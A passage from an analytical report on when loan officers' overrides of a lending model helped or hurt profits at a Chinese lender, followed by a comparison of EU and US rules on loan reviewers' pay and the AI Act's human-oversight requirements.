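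That is partly because this lender rarely loses money. The company counts a borrower as in default after a payment is more than 10 days late, but it usually recovers at least the sum it lent. Its collectors visit borrowers and may contact their relatives and business associates to shame them into paying. If that fails, the company sues, and borrowers can't escape the debt through personal bankruptcy. So few borrowers failed to repay the principal that Chen and colleagues couldn't study how overrides affected defaults. Because nearly everyone eventually pays, a larger loan is nearly always more profitable, and the profit formula doesn't deduct collection costs.

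### What an override of a refusal was worth

The model had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans in the sample. In the December draft, Chen and colleagues compared each of these loans with a loan on the terms listed in the model's report, as though the model had approved it. In the revision, they replaced the model's interest rate with the average rate on loans from the previous month, reasoning that the lender would have refused the applicant and lent the money to someone else. But they still used the loan amount in the model's report, although a lender that refused the applicant could have lent the full amount the officer approved to someone else.

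Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model refuses an applicant but lists terms of 40,000 yuan at 20%. The officer lends 100,000 for a year at 14%, and the borrower repays in full. The money costs the lender 2%, so the loan earns 12,000. Here is how the override looks under different assumptions about what the lender would otherwise have done:

| Without the override, the lender would have | Profit it would have earned | Gain from the override |
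|---|---|---|
| Lent 40,000 to the same borrower at 20% (December draft) | 7,200 | +4.8% |
| Lent 40,000 at last month's average rate of 15% (revision) | 5,200 | +6.8% |
| Refused and lent nothing | 0 | +12% |
| Refused and lent 100,000 to someone else at 15% | 13,000 | −1% |

Neither version of the study compares the result of an override with that of refusing the loan. Refusing the loan is the right comparison if the lender has money to spare and too few customers, but if it has more good applicants than money, an override should be compared with lending to the next applicant. The company brought officers back partly to reach more customers, which suggests that it was short of borrowers.

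In that case, the overrides probably made money as a group. The officers' loans earned 13,153 yuan each on average, and three fifths of them were overrides. The overrides could have broken even or lost money only if the other loans had earned more than 33,000 yuan each on average. The study's figures don't subtract the cost of the officers and debt collectors.

The model rejected many borrowers who later repaid, so it was either too strict or unable to charge enough under the cap. This may explain why overruling it so often did no obvious harm. In another field experiment, Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that people improved on a very accurate lending algorithm by correcting a few of its mistakes. He says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that following the algorithm was the sensible choice in most cases.

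### Which decisions did better

Chen and colleagues then looked at when officers did better or worse against the model, adjusting for the month, the borrower's industry and the officer. The effects below are in percentage points of the sum lent. An effect of −1 means that, on a loan of 100,000 yuan, the amount the officer's decision earned relative to the model's terms was 1,000 yuan lower than on her other loans.

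| Circumstance | Share of loans | Effect, December draft | Effect, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower from the officer's home province | 5.0% | −1.05 | −1.00 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 55.1% | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Approval between 4 and 5 pm on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 | dropped |
| Borrower owes money to other lenders | 38.3% | −1.39 | −1.47 |
| Officer's notes mention family support | 7.7% | +0.86 | +0.46 |
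| Officer's notes are unusually long | 26.9% | +0.52 | +0.37 |
| Borrower came through a referral | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.22 |

The shares come from the December draft, and the revised effects from Chen and colleagues' slides of May 2026.

Any extra knowledge an officer had about people from her own province didn't make up for the favours she seems to have done them. The effect was about as large among loans that never went into default, so the favours probably came through generous terms rather than lending to people who couldn't pay. In the December draft, the effect was also concentrated in loans where the officer had overruled the model's refusal. It was −1.62 points on those loans and −0.49 points on loans the model had approved, though the smaller figure could be due to chance.

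Another Chinese lender, which lends against cars, reduced a similar problem by letting an algorithm set the loan amount and allowing officers to override it. *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that this substantially narrowed the gap between local and non-local borrowers in how much they could borrow against a car, and that officers made only modest changes to the algorithm's amounts. Giving officers a credit score as advice did not narrow the gap. Officers in Zhejiang have to decide on every application, so they have more opportunities to do favours.

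The pressure to keep up with colleagues came from bonuses and a large screen in the officers' meeting room that showed everyone's approvals in real time. Officers who approved more loans were likely to earn a higher bonus, a milder form of the volume pay in the US pilot. Chen and colleagues counted an officer as under pressure if she had approved fewer loans since the start of the day than the officers' average for the same hours in the previous week. Approvals made under pressure earned 0.7 points less relative to the model.

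Part of that gap may exist because some of the loans approved "under pressure" were hard cases that were more likely to go bad anyway. Each officer approved only about three to five loans a day, so an hour spent on one difficult application could put her behind.

There is only weak evidence of a Friday-afternoon effect, which would fit the same explanation because officers may have rushed to meet a weekly target. In the December draft, the effect was no longer statistically significant once the regression included the other circumstances, and the revision leaves it out.

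### What officers wrote down

An officer's notes record information from the meeting that the model didn't have. In one case, a lawsuit would have counted against the borrower in the data, but the officer wrote, "The client has a legal case pending, but he is the plaintiff." Chen and colleagues searched the notes for explanations like this one, offers of help from family members, and comments on the business's prospects.

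Officers did better against the model when their notes contained such information. In the December draft, most of the benefit came from low-side overrides. Explaining a lawsuit added 1.07 points when the officer had overruled a refusal and an insignificant 0.16 when the model had approved the loan. That makes sense, because a model might wrongly refuse a borrower over a lawsuit that the officer can explain.

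The result on soft information is also the one that depends most on how Chen and colleagues estimate the model's profit. In one check, they assumed that a borrower would have drawn the same sum under the model's limit if the limit allowed it, as in the 100,000-yuan example. The benefits of long notes, family support and good prospects then shrank to levels that could be due to chance. Explanations of lawsuits and odd cash flows still helped, by 0.18 points. The harm from falling behind colleagues shrank from 0.64 to 0.41 points but remained clear.

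Another check used the officer's actual profit as the outcome and the model's estimated profit as one of the predictors. The effect of hometown ties disappeared in that test. Chen and colleagues say that their conclusions remain the same across these checks. That is true of the results for officers who were behind their colleagues, for borrowers with debts elsewhere, and for applications that came through customer officers in remote areas, where officers also did worse against the model. The other results are less consistent.

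These circumstances explain little, individually or together. The full regression in the December draft, which includes 13 of them plus the month, industry and officer, accounts for about 3% of the variation in officers' results. A lender could use the regression to decide where to look for bad overrides, but not to tell whether a particular override was bad.

### When defaults began to count

On 1 July 2024 the company introduced its first formal policy for evaluating loan officers. Until then they had earned a negotiated salary and a bonus. The policy gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans she had approved in the previous 12 months.

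In the terms of the first section's model, a default now cost the officer something, so she had more reason to find out about the borrower and less reason to do favours. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of each circumstance separately for the two halves of the year. These are the figures from the revised version:

| Effect on the officer's result when | January to June | July to December |
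|---|---|---|
| Notes mention family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes discuss the business's prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Borrower is from the officer's home province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer is behind colleagues | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower owes money to other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asks for data the model already had | −0.35 | −0.74 |
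| Approval comes in the busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

The changes for business prospects and for requests for data are of borderline statistical significance. The rest are unlikely to be chance.

Officers who wrote about soft information did better against the model after July. Most of the harm from hometown ties and from working with customer officers in remote areas disappeared. The company expects its loan officers to judge how reliable the customer officers are, which is harder when they are far away. A loan officer whose evaluation depends on defaults has more reason to question what a distant colleague tells her.

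Falling behind colleagues did more damage than before, perhaps partly because the policy also made the number of approvals a formal part of the evaluation for the first time. The screen was still on the wall, and an approval counted at once, whereas a default could take months to appear. Defaults could also come too late to count, because officers set an average term of about two years but the default rate covered only loans approved in the past 12 months.

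More than half of the loans came from officers who were behind, so this one change offset a good deal of the improvement. The December draft measured four kinds of bad incentive, and three of them did less harm after July: hometown ties, Friday afternoons, and accepting an interest rate as low as the customer officer had suggested. Multiplying each change by the share of loans it affected gives a gain of about 0.25 points per loan for these three and a loss of about 0.26 for the fourth, falling behind. These totals are rough, because each underlying figure is a gap between two groups of loans and either group may have changed.

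The change in evaluation was also associated with worse results on complicated cases. Chen and colleagues treat a borrower's other debts as a sign of complexity, because the model is better than people at weighing many debts at once. They think officers who insist on their own judgement in these cases are showing algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better. One officer told them that she and her colleagues, with more than ten years of experience, judged better than the model. They also suggest that deciding became more tiring once loan quality mattered, which would explain the worse results in the busiest hours.

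More cautious lending would also produce these results. An officer who fears a default might cut the limit for a borrower with debts at other lenders. The study assumes that the borrower would have repaid the larger sum too, so the officer's caution can only appear as lost profit. The company's evaluation of officers may encourage this caution. If it counts a loan as a default once a payment is more than 10 days late, as the company does elsewhere, it penalises officers for borrowers who pay late but still earn the lender a profit.

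### Whether the new evaluation caused the change

All the officers came under the new policy on the same day, so there was no group on the old one for comparison. Other differences between the two halves of the year could explain the results. For example, the officers had six more months of practice with the model by the end of 2024, and business conditions may have changed.

The loans may also have differed. The study includes 11,374 loans from the first half of the year and 7,113 from the second. Chen and colleagues dropped any loan with money still outstanding when they collected their data, and later loans had less time to fall due. The second-half sample therefore probably contains a larger share of borrowers who needed money for a short time. These borrowers might be easier or harder to judge from a conversation.

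Monthly figures would help identify the cause. If the harm from hometown ties was steady until June and fell in July, the policy would be the likely cause. A gradual fall that began in the spring would suggest that officers were learning on the job. Chen and colleagues compare the first half of the year with the second, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

They also don't report how the officers' average result against the model changed in July, which a lender considering the same policy would want to know first. The study shows that the quality of overrides depended on different things after the policy change, but not whether overrides got better overall.

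The direction of the results is still believable because it fits what happened in other settings. In the Indian experiment, a bonus with a penalty for defaults made officers read more of each file. The Chinese lender's evaluations combined a penalty for defaults with a loan count, and officers still felt pressure from the count.

### Applications that left no record

Chen and colleagues have data only on approved loans, because Chinese data-protection law doesn't allow the company to keep information on applicants it refused. The 60.9% figure is therefore the share of approvals that were overrides, and it doesn't show how often officers overruled a refusal. For example, if the model approves 39 applicants and refuses 161, and officers approve those 39 and also 61 of the refused applicants, 61% of approved loans are overrides but officers have overruled 38% of refusals. If the model had refused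 600 people, the same 61 overrides would be about 10% of refusals.

The study includes no high-side overrides, in which an officer refuses someone the model has approved. The company told Chen and colleagues that these are rare, and if that is true, leaving them out matters little for the average result. Liu suggests that the company count them. He would worry little if they were under 5% of applications, and a lot more if they were 20% to 30%.

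He also argues that the missing refusals could make soft information look more valuable than it is. For example, the model might refuse two applicants whose children have promised to help with the debt. The officer believes one family and approves the loan. She doubts the other and refuses, and the record disappears. The data then contain only the promises she found convincing, so such promises look like a better sign of repayment than they are. The missing refusals probably came from stricter officers, so the study may also understate the harm that lenient officers did through favouritism.

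A lender can avoid most of these problems by randomizing some decisions, as Costello and colleagues did when they gave a random half of suppliers a slider. The Chinese company could apply the model's terms to a random one in 20 of the loans that both the model and the officer would approve. It would then see how borrowers repay on those terms instead of having to assume how they would. To study applicants the model refuses, Liu proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the model's approval cut-off. The two groups should be almost equally risky, so a large difference in how officers' loans to them turn out would come mainly from what the officers knew or wanted.

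## Rules on reviewers' pay in the EU and the US

The lender in Zhejiang chose how to evaluate its loan officers, but lawmakers in the EU and the US limit what some lenders can reward. The bonus in the US pilot, which was based on the dollars an officer lent, the number of loans she made and her speed, shows how the rules differ. The binding rules on pay would not have applied to it, because they cover only loans to consumers and the officers lent to small businesses. If the officers had been lending to consumers, EU law would have banned the part for the number of loans and probably the part for dollars lent, while the US mortgage rule would have allowed both.

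### Pay for EU staff who assess borrowers

The EU's Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014, which covers home loans, requires member states to make lenders avoid conflicts of interest when they pay staff who assess creditworthiness, in particular by ensuring that "remuneration is not contingent on the number or proportion of applications accepted". The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, extends this rule to other consumer loans in almost the same words. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a legal blog, member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws and must apply them from 20 November 2026.

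A bonus for each loan approved clearly breaks this rule. So does a bonus for the share of applications approved, which is close to the "pull-through yield" that Agarwal and Wang say made up half of the pilot's bonus.

Neither directive mentions the amount lent. Suppose one officer approves a single loan of €40,000 and another approves four loans of €10,000. A bonus based on the amount lent would pay them the same, so a lender could argue that it doesn't depend on the number of approvals. But each officer would still earn more by approving the next applicant, which is the conflict of interest that the directives are meant to prevent. The ban on paying by number of approvals is the directives' main example of how to avoid it. Pay policies must also not encourage more risk than the lender has decided to tolerate. A court would probably reject the lender's argument, though the text leaves some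 room for it.

The text also lets lenders apply these principles in a way that suits their size and the complexity of their business, so a small lender might get more leeway.

Staff who don't assess creditworthiness face looser limits. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender can't tie the pay of staff who advise consumers to sales targets. Everyone else is covered by the general requirement that pay must not get in the way of treating consumers honestly and fairly. An EU consumer lender with separate customer officers, like those in Zhejiang, might therefore be able to pay them a modest volume bonus while paying none to the colleagues who make the decisions. The bonus would give customer officers a reason to present weak applicants favourably.

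Banning volume pay also doesn't give an officer a financial reason to investigate. In the first section's model, an officer on a flat salary earns the same whatever she decides, so G, B and R are equal and a check is worth p(R − B) = 0 to her. Her pay gives her no reason to make a bad override or to look for a good one.

Adding a penalty for defaults doesn't solve this on its own. If an officer gets nothing extra for a repaid loan or a refusal and loses 120 for a default, her cut-off is 0/120, or zero, and she does best by refusing everyone. She will lend only if a repaid loan earns her more than a refusal. The contract that worked best in the Indian experiment met this condition by paying Rs 50 for each repaid loan. It is unclear whether the directives would allow such a contract for consumer loans, because the bonus depends on repayment but an officer also has to approve loans to earn it.

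Rewarding accurate ratings is safer, because an officer can earn the bonus by correctly giving a weak applicant a low rating. The Chinese bank that made officers sign their ratings had the records needed to pay such a bonus, but only for ratings of firms it lent to.

### A consumer's right to a human reviewer

The European Parliament and Council also gave consumers a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of their personal data to assess them. A consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant how to contest the decision and, where the right to human intervention applies, must also tell them about that right.

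Most people who use the right will probably be applicants the lender refused, so successful requests will usually end in low-side overrides. Under the directive, a lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay, so the reviewer has to reach a different assessment and can't simply waive the first one. The lender must also verify the information it uses, where necessary against independently verifiable documents, and keep a record of it.

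These requirements make overrides based on hard information that the model lacked much easier than overrides based on soft information. If an applicant's income fell last year, the reviewer can put a contract for a new job on file, but she has little to record if an applicant merely strikes her as honest. The verification rule also makes it harder for her to do favours. If her assessment is faulty, the lender can't later cancel the loan for that reason unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

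The rule on pay should cover these reviewers too, since they assess creditworthiness, but it wouldn't stop a lender from paying them for each review they finish. In an invented example, a lender pays 6 per review. Confirming a refusal takes 10 minutes and overturning one takes 30, because the reviewer has to document why the applicant can repay. She therefore earns 36 an hour by confirming refusals and 12 an hour by overturning them. Although her pay doesn't depend on how many applicants she accepts, she has a reason to ignore good evidence that an applicant can repay. An hourly wage would remove this incentive.

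### What a US mortgage lender can reward

The US rule was first meant to protect borrowers from loan officers and brokers who steered them into expensive mortgages. The Federal Reserve's 2010 rule, *Truth in Lending*, banned paying loan officers and brokers according to a loan's terms, except for the amount lent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued the current version, *Loan Originator Compensation Requirements Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2013), to implement limits that Congress set in the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial crisis.

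The rule covers "loan originators", who arrange home loans for consumers or help them apply. Under the CFPB's official commentary, the test is whether an originator's pay would have been different if a term of the loan had been different. A lender therefore can't pay an originator more for a 7% mortgage than for a 6% one. It also can't base pay on a factor that stands in for the loan's terms if the originator can influence that factor. For example, a lender that keeps only its five-year loans and sells its 30-year loans to investors can't pay more for the loans it keeps, because that would reward originators for steering borrowers into five-year loans.

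The commentary also lists what a lender may reward, and the list includes most of what the EU directives forbid:

| What the bonus rewards | EU rule for staff who assess consumers | US rule for mortgage originators |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | Bans it | Allows it |
| Share of applications that become loans | Bans it | Allows it |
| Amount lent | Doesn't mention it, but probably bans it | Allows it at a fixed percentage |
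| Interest rate | Doesn't mention it | Bans it |
| Long-term performance of the loans | Doesn't mention it | Allows it |
| Accurate and complete files | Doesn't mention it | Allows it |

The US rule would therefore have allowed a mortgage lender to base pay on both dollars lent and the number of loans. One example in the commentary is a fixed quarterly bonus for reaching a monthly volume target, which is close to what the pilot did. The US bank could also have added loan performance to the formula.

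The main limit on paying by loan amount is that the percentage must be the same for loans of every size. A lender can pay 1% of each loan with a minimum of $1,000 and a maximum of $5,000, but it can't pay 1% on large loans and 3% on small ones. Under the 1% scheme, an originator who persuades someone to borrow $250,000 instead of $200,000 earns an extra $500. A fixed percentage would therefore still have given the pilot's officers a reason to lend more than borrowers asked for.

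The rule restricts profit-sharing more than volume commissions, because a lender's profits depend on the interest rates its borrowers pay. A bonus from mortgage profits generally can't exceed 10% of an originator's total pay, while volume commissions have no such limit. In one of the CFPB's examples, an originator with $80,000 in commissions, a $10,000 pension contribution and a $10,000 profit bonus is exactly at the limit. The rule thus caps a bonus that might fall when loans go bad but not commissions that don't depend on repayment, although a lender can still reward loan performance directly.

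The rule also leaves out many of the people who make overrides. The CFPB's *Prohibited acts or practices and certain requirements for credit*, an older edition of the commentary, excludes underwriters, who decide whether an applicant qualifies, as long as only an originator tells the consumer the decision. The EU directives cover these people. A US mortgage lender could pay its underwriters for each approval without breaking this rule, even though they can override a failing score.

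### Efforts to repeal the US rule

*CFPB Post-Crisis Mortgage Loan Pay Rule Eyed for Trump Rollback* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reported that the CFPB sent five early-stage proposals to the White House for review in June 2025 and marked only the pay rule for rescission. Three months later, *LO Comp Rule Compliance Crucial in Spite of CFPB Pullback* (Clark, 2025) cited an industry lawyer's view that rescission wouldn't fully free lenders from the rule's requirements. A likely reason is that Congress wrote the main restrictions into the Dodd-Frank Act, which the CFPB can't repeal.

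Since then the effort has slowed, and the rule still applies. An executive order on mortgage credit in March 2026 didn't mention originators' pay. In June a senior CFPB adviser, Elie Greenbaum, said that the agency wasn't ignoring the issue and invited comments, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026). In July the CFPB listed the rule as a long-term action in its agenda, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Days later it asked for public comments on mortgage rules, but originators' pay isn't among the topics listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Seeks Comment on Changes to Mortgage Disclosure and Rescission Requirements* (2026). By mid-October the industry was still waiting for a change, and a lawyer quoted in Sexton's *Industry disappointed CFPB hasn't done more on LO comp, TRID* (2026) was a little surprised that none had come.

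Lenders mostly want to be able to cut an originator's pay on a particular loan. At present, if a lender lowers its interest rate to match a competitor, it can't reduce the originator's commission to help cover the cost. The originator can give up some pay only to cover unforeseeable closing costs. Consumer Finance Monitor (2025), a law-firm blog, also discusses pay cuts for an originator's own mistakes, such as forgetting to disclose a cost.

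National Mortgage Professional's *CHLA Uses Trump Mortgage Order To Renew Push For LO Comp Reform* reports that a lenders' trade group, the CHLA, thinks the US rule on loan officers' pay discourages small mortgages and price cuts. Broker advocates support limited changes but warn that scrapping the rule could bring back steering.

The current rule affects overrides of a loan's price. Suppose an originator earns $3,000 on a mortgage and asks her employer for an exception that costs it $1,000, saying the borrower has a better offer elsewhere. Her commission stays at $3,000, so she has an incentive to ask whether or not the other offer exists. If she had to cover $300 of the cost, she would ask less often for borrowers who would have accepted the original price, but also for borrowers who really did have a better offer.

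Full repeal would allow such pay cuts. It would also let lenders reward originators for charging higher interest rates than the computer recommended, unless the Dodd-Frank Act still prevented this. It would not affect volume pay, which the rule already allows.

### Guidance for banks

Bank supervisors give more guidance on loan quality, and it covers more than consumer loans. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that sets common standards for bank supervision, issued guidelines on loan origination in 2020. Under these guidelines, banks should link the variable pay of staff who grant credit to the long-term quality of the loans, and keep people out of decisions in which they have a personal interest. The pilot's bonus formula would not have met the pay guideline because it didn't count repayment. A bonus for dollars lent might meet it if the bank added a measure of loan quality.

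However, volume can still dominate. The officers in Zhejiang felt pressure to match their colleagues' approvals even after defaults began to count.

US regulators issued similar guidance on bank incentive pay in 2010. It covers loan officers as a group because their combined lending can put a bank at risk, even if no single officer's lending could. It suggests adjusting bonuses for risk, deferring payment, measuring performance over longer periods and making pay less sensitive to short-term results. The guidance doesn't ban pay based on the number or dollar value of loans, but the pilot's monthly targets and immediate bonuses were nearly the opposite of what the guidance recommends.

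A lender that follows the San Francisco Fed's guidance on overrides, described in the first section, would notice an officer who suddenly approves many applicants with failing scores. It would learn much less about officers like the experienced ones at the Swiss banks, who inflated ratings through their answers to the questionnaire. Supervisors could ask lenders to report how overridden loans perform, broken down by how the approving officers are paid. They could then see an increase in defaults after a change in pay, even if the number of overrides stayed the same.

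### Human overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Global Relay, a compliance company, noted this classification while the Act was still a proposal, and lawmakers kept it. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the start of the requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027.

A company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to the tendency to trust its output too much, interpret that output correctly, and disregard or override it. The lender that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

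None of these requirements concerns pay. An officer who understood the model perfectly and had full authority to overrule it could meet them while receiving a bonus for every loan she approved, which would give her a reason to override every refusal. The Act would therefore not have stopped a bonus based on dollars lent or on the number of loans. If the same officer assessed consumers, the Consumer Credit Directive would restrict a bonus based on the number of loans, and probably one based on dollars lent.

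The Act's warning about trusting the machine too much also doesn't address the opposite mistake, overruling it too often. The Egyptian officers who overruled Jung's chatbot would have done better by always following it. An overseer who reads the Act as encouragement to disagree more often could make lending worse, especially if her model is good and she has no information that it lacks.

### Enforcement and effects

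US enforcement has focused on interest rates. In 2013 the CFPB announced that Castle & Cooke Mortgage, a Utah-based lender, would pay about $13 million in refunds and penalties to settle claims that it gave loan officers bigger quarterly bonuses for selling mortgages with higher rates. The case shows that the CFPB has enforced the ban on tying pay to loan terms, but it isn't evidence about the quality of credit decisions, because a borrower can repay an overpriced loan in full.

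The Consumer Credit Directive's pay rule has not yet taken effect, and none of the studies described so far measures how the Mortgage Credit Directive affected lending. Researchers could test the new rule, which covers consumer loans but not small-business loans, by comparing the two types of loan at the same banks before and after November 2026. They could also use banks that had already stopped paying by volume as a second comparison. If the rule improves decisions, consumer loans should default less often at the banks that had to change their pay, even among borrowers with the same scores.

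One difficulty is that a bank whose officers handle both kinds of loan may change everyone's pay at once, and the small-business loans would then improve too. Researchers would also need to count refusals, since a bank that replaced bonuses with flat salaries might have fewer defaults only because its officers had stopped approving anyone the score refused.
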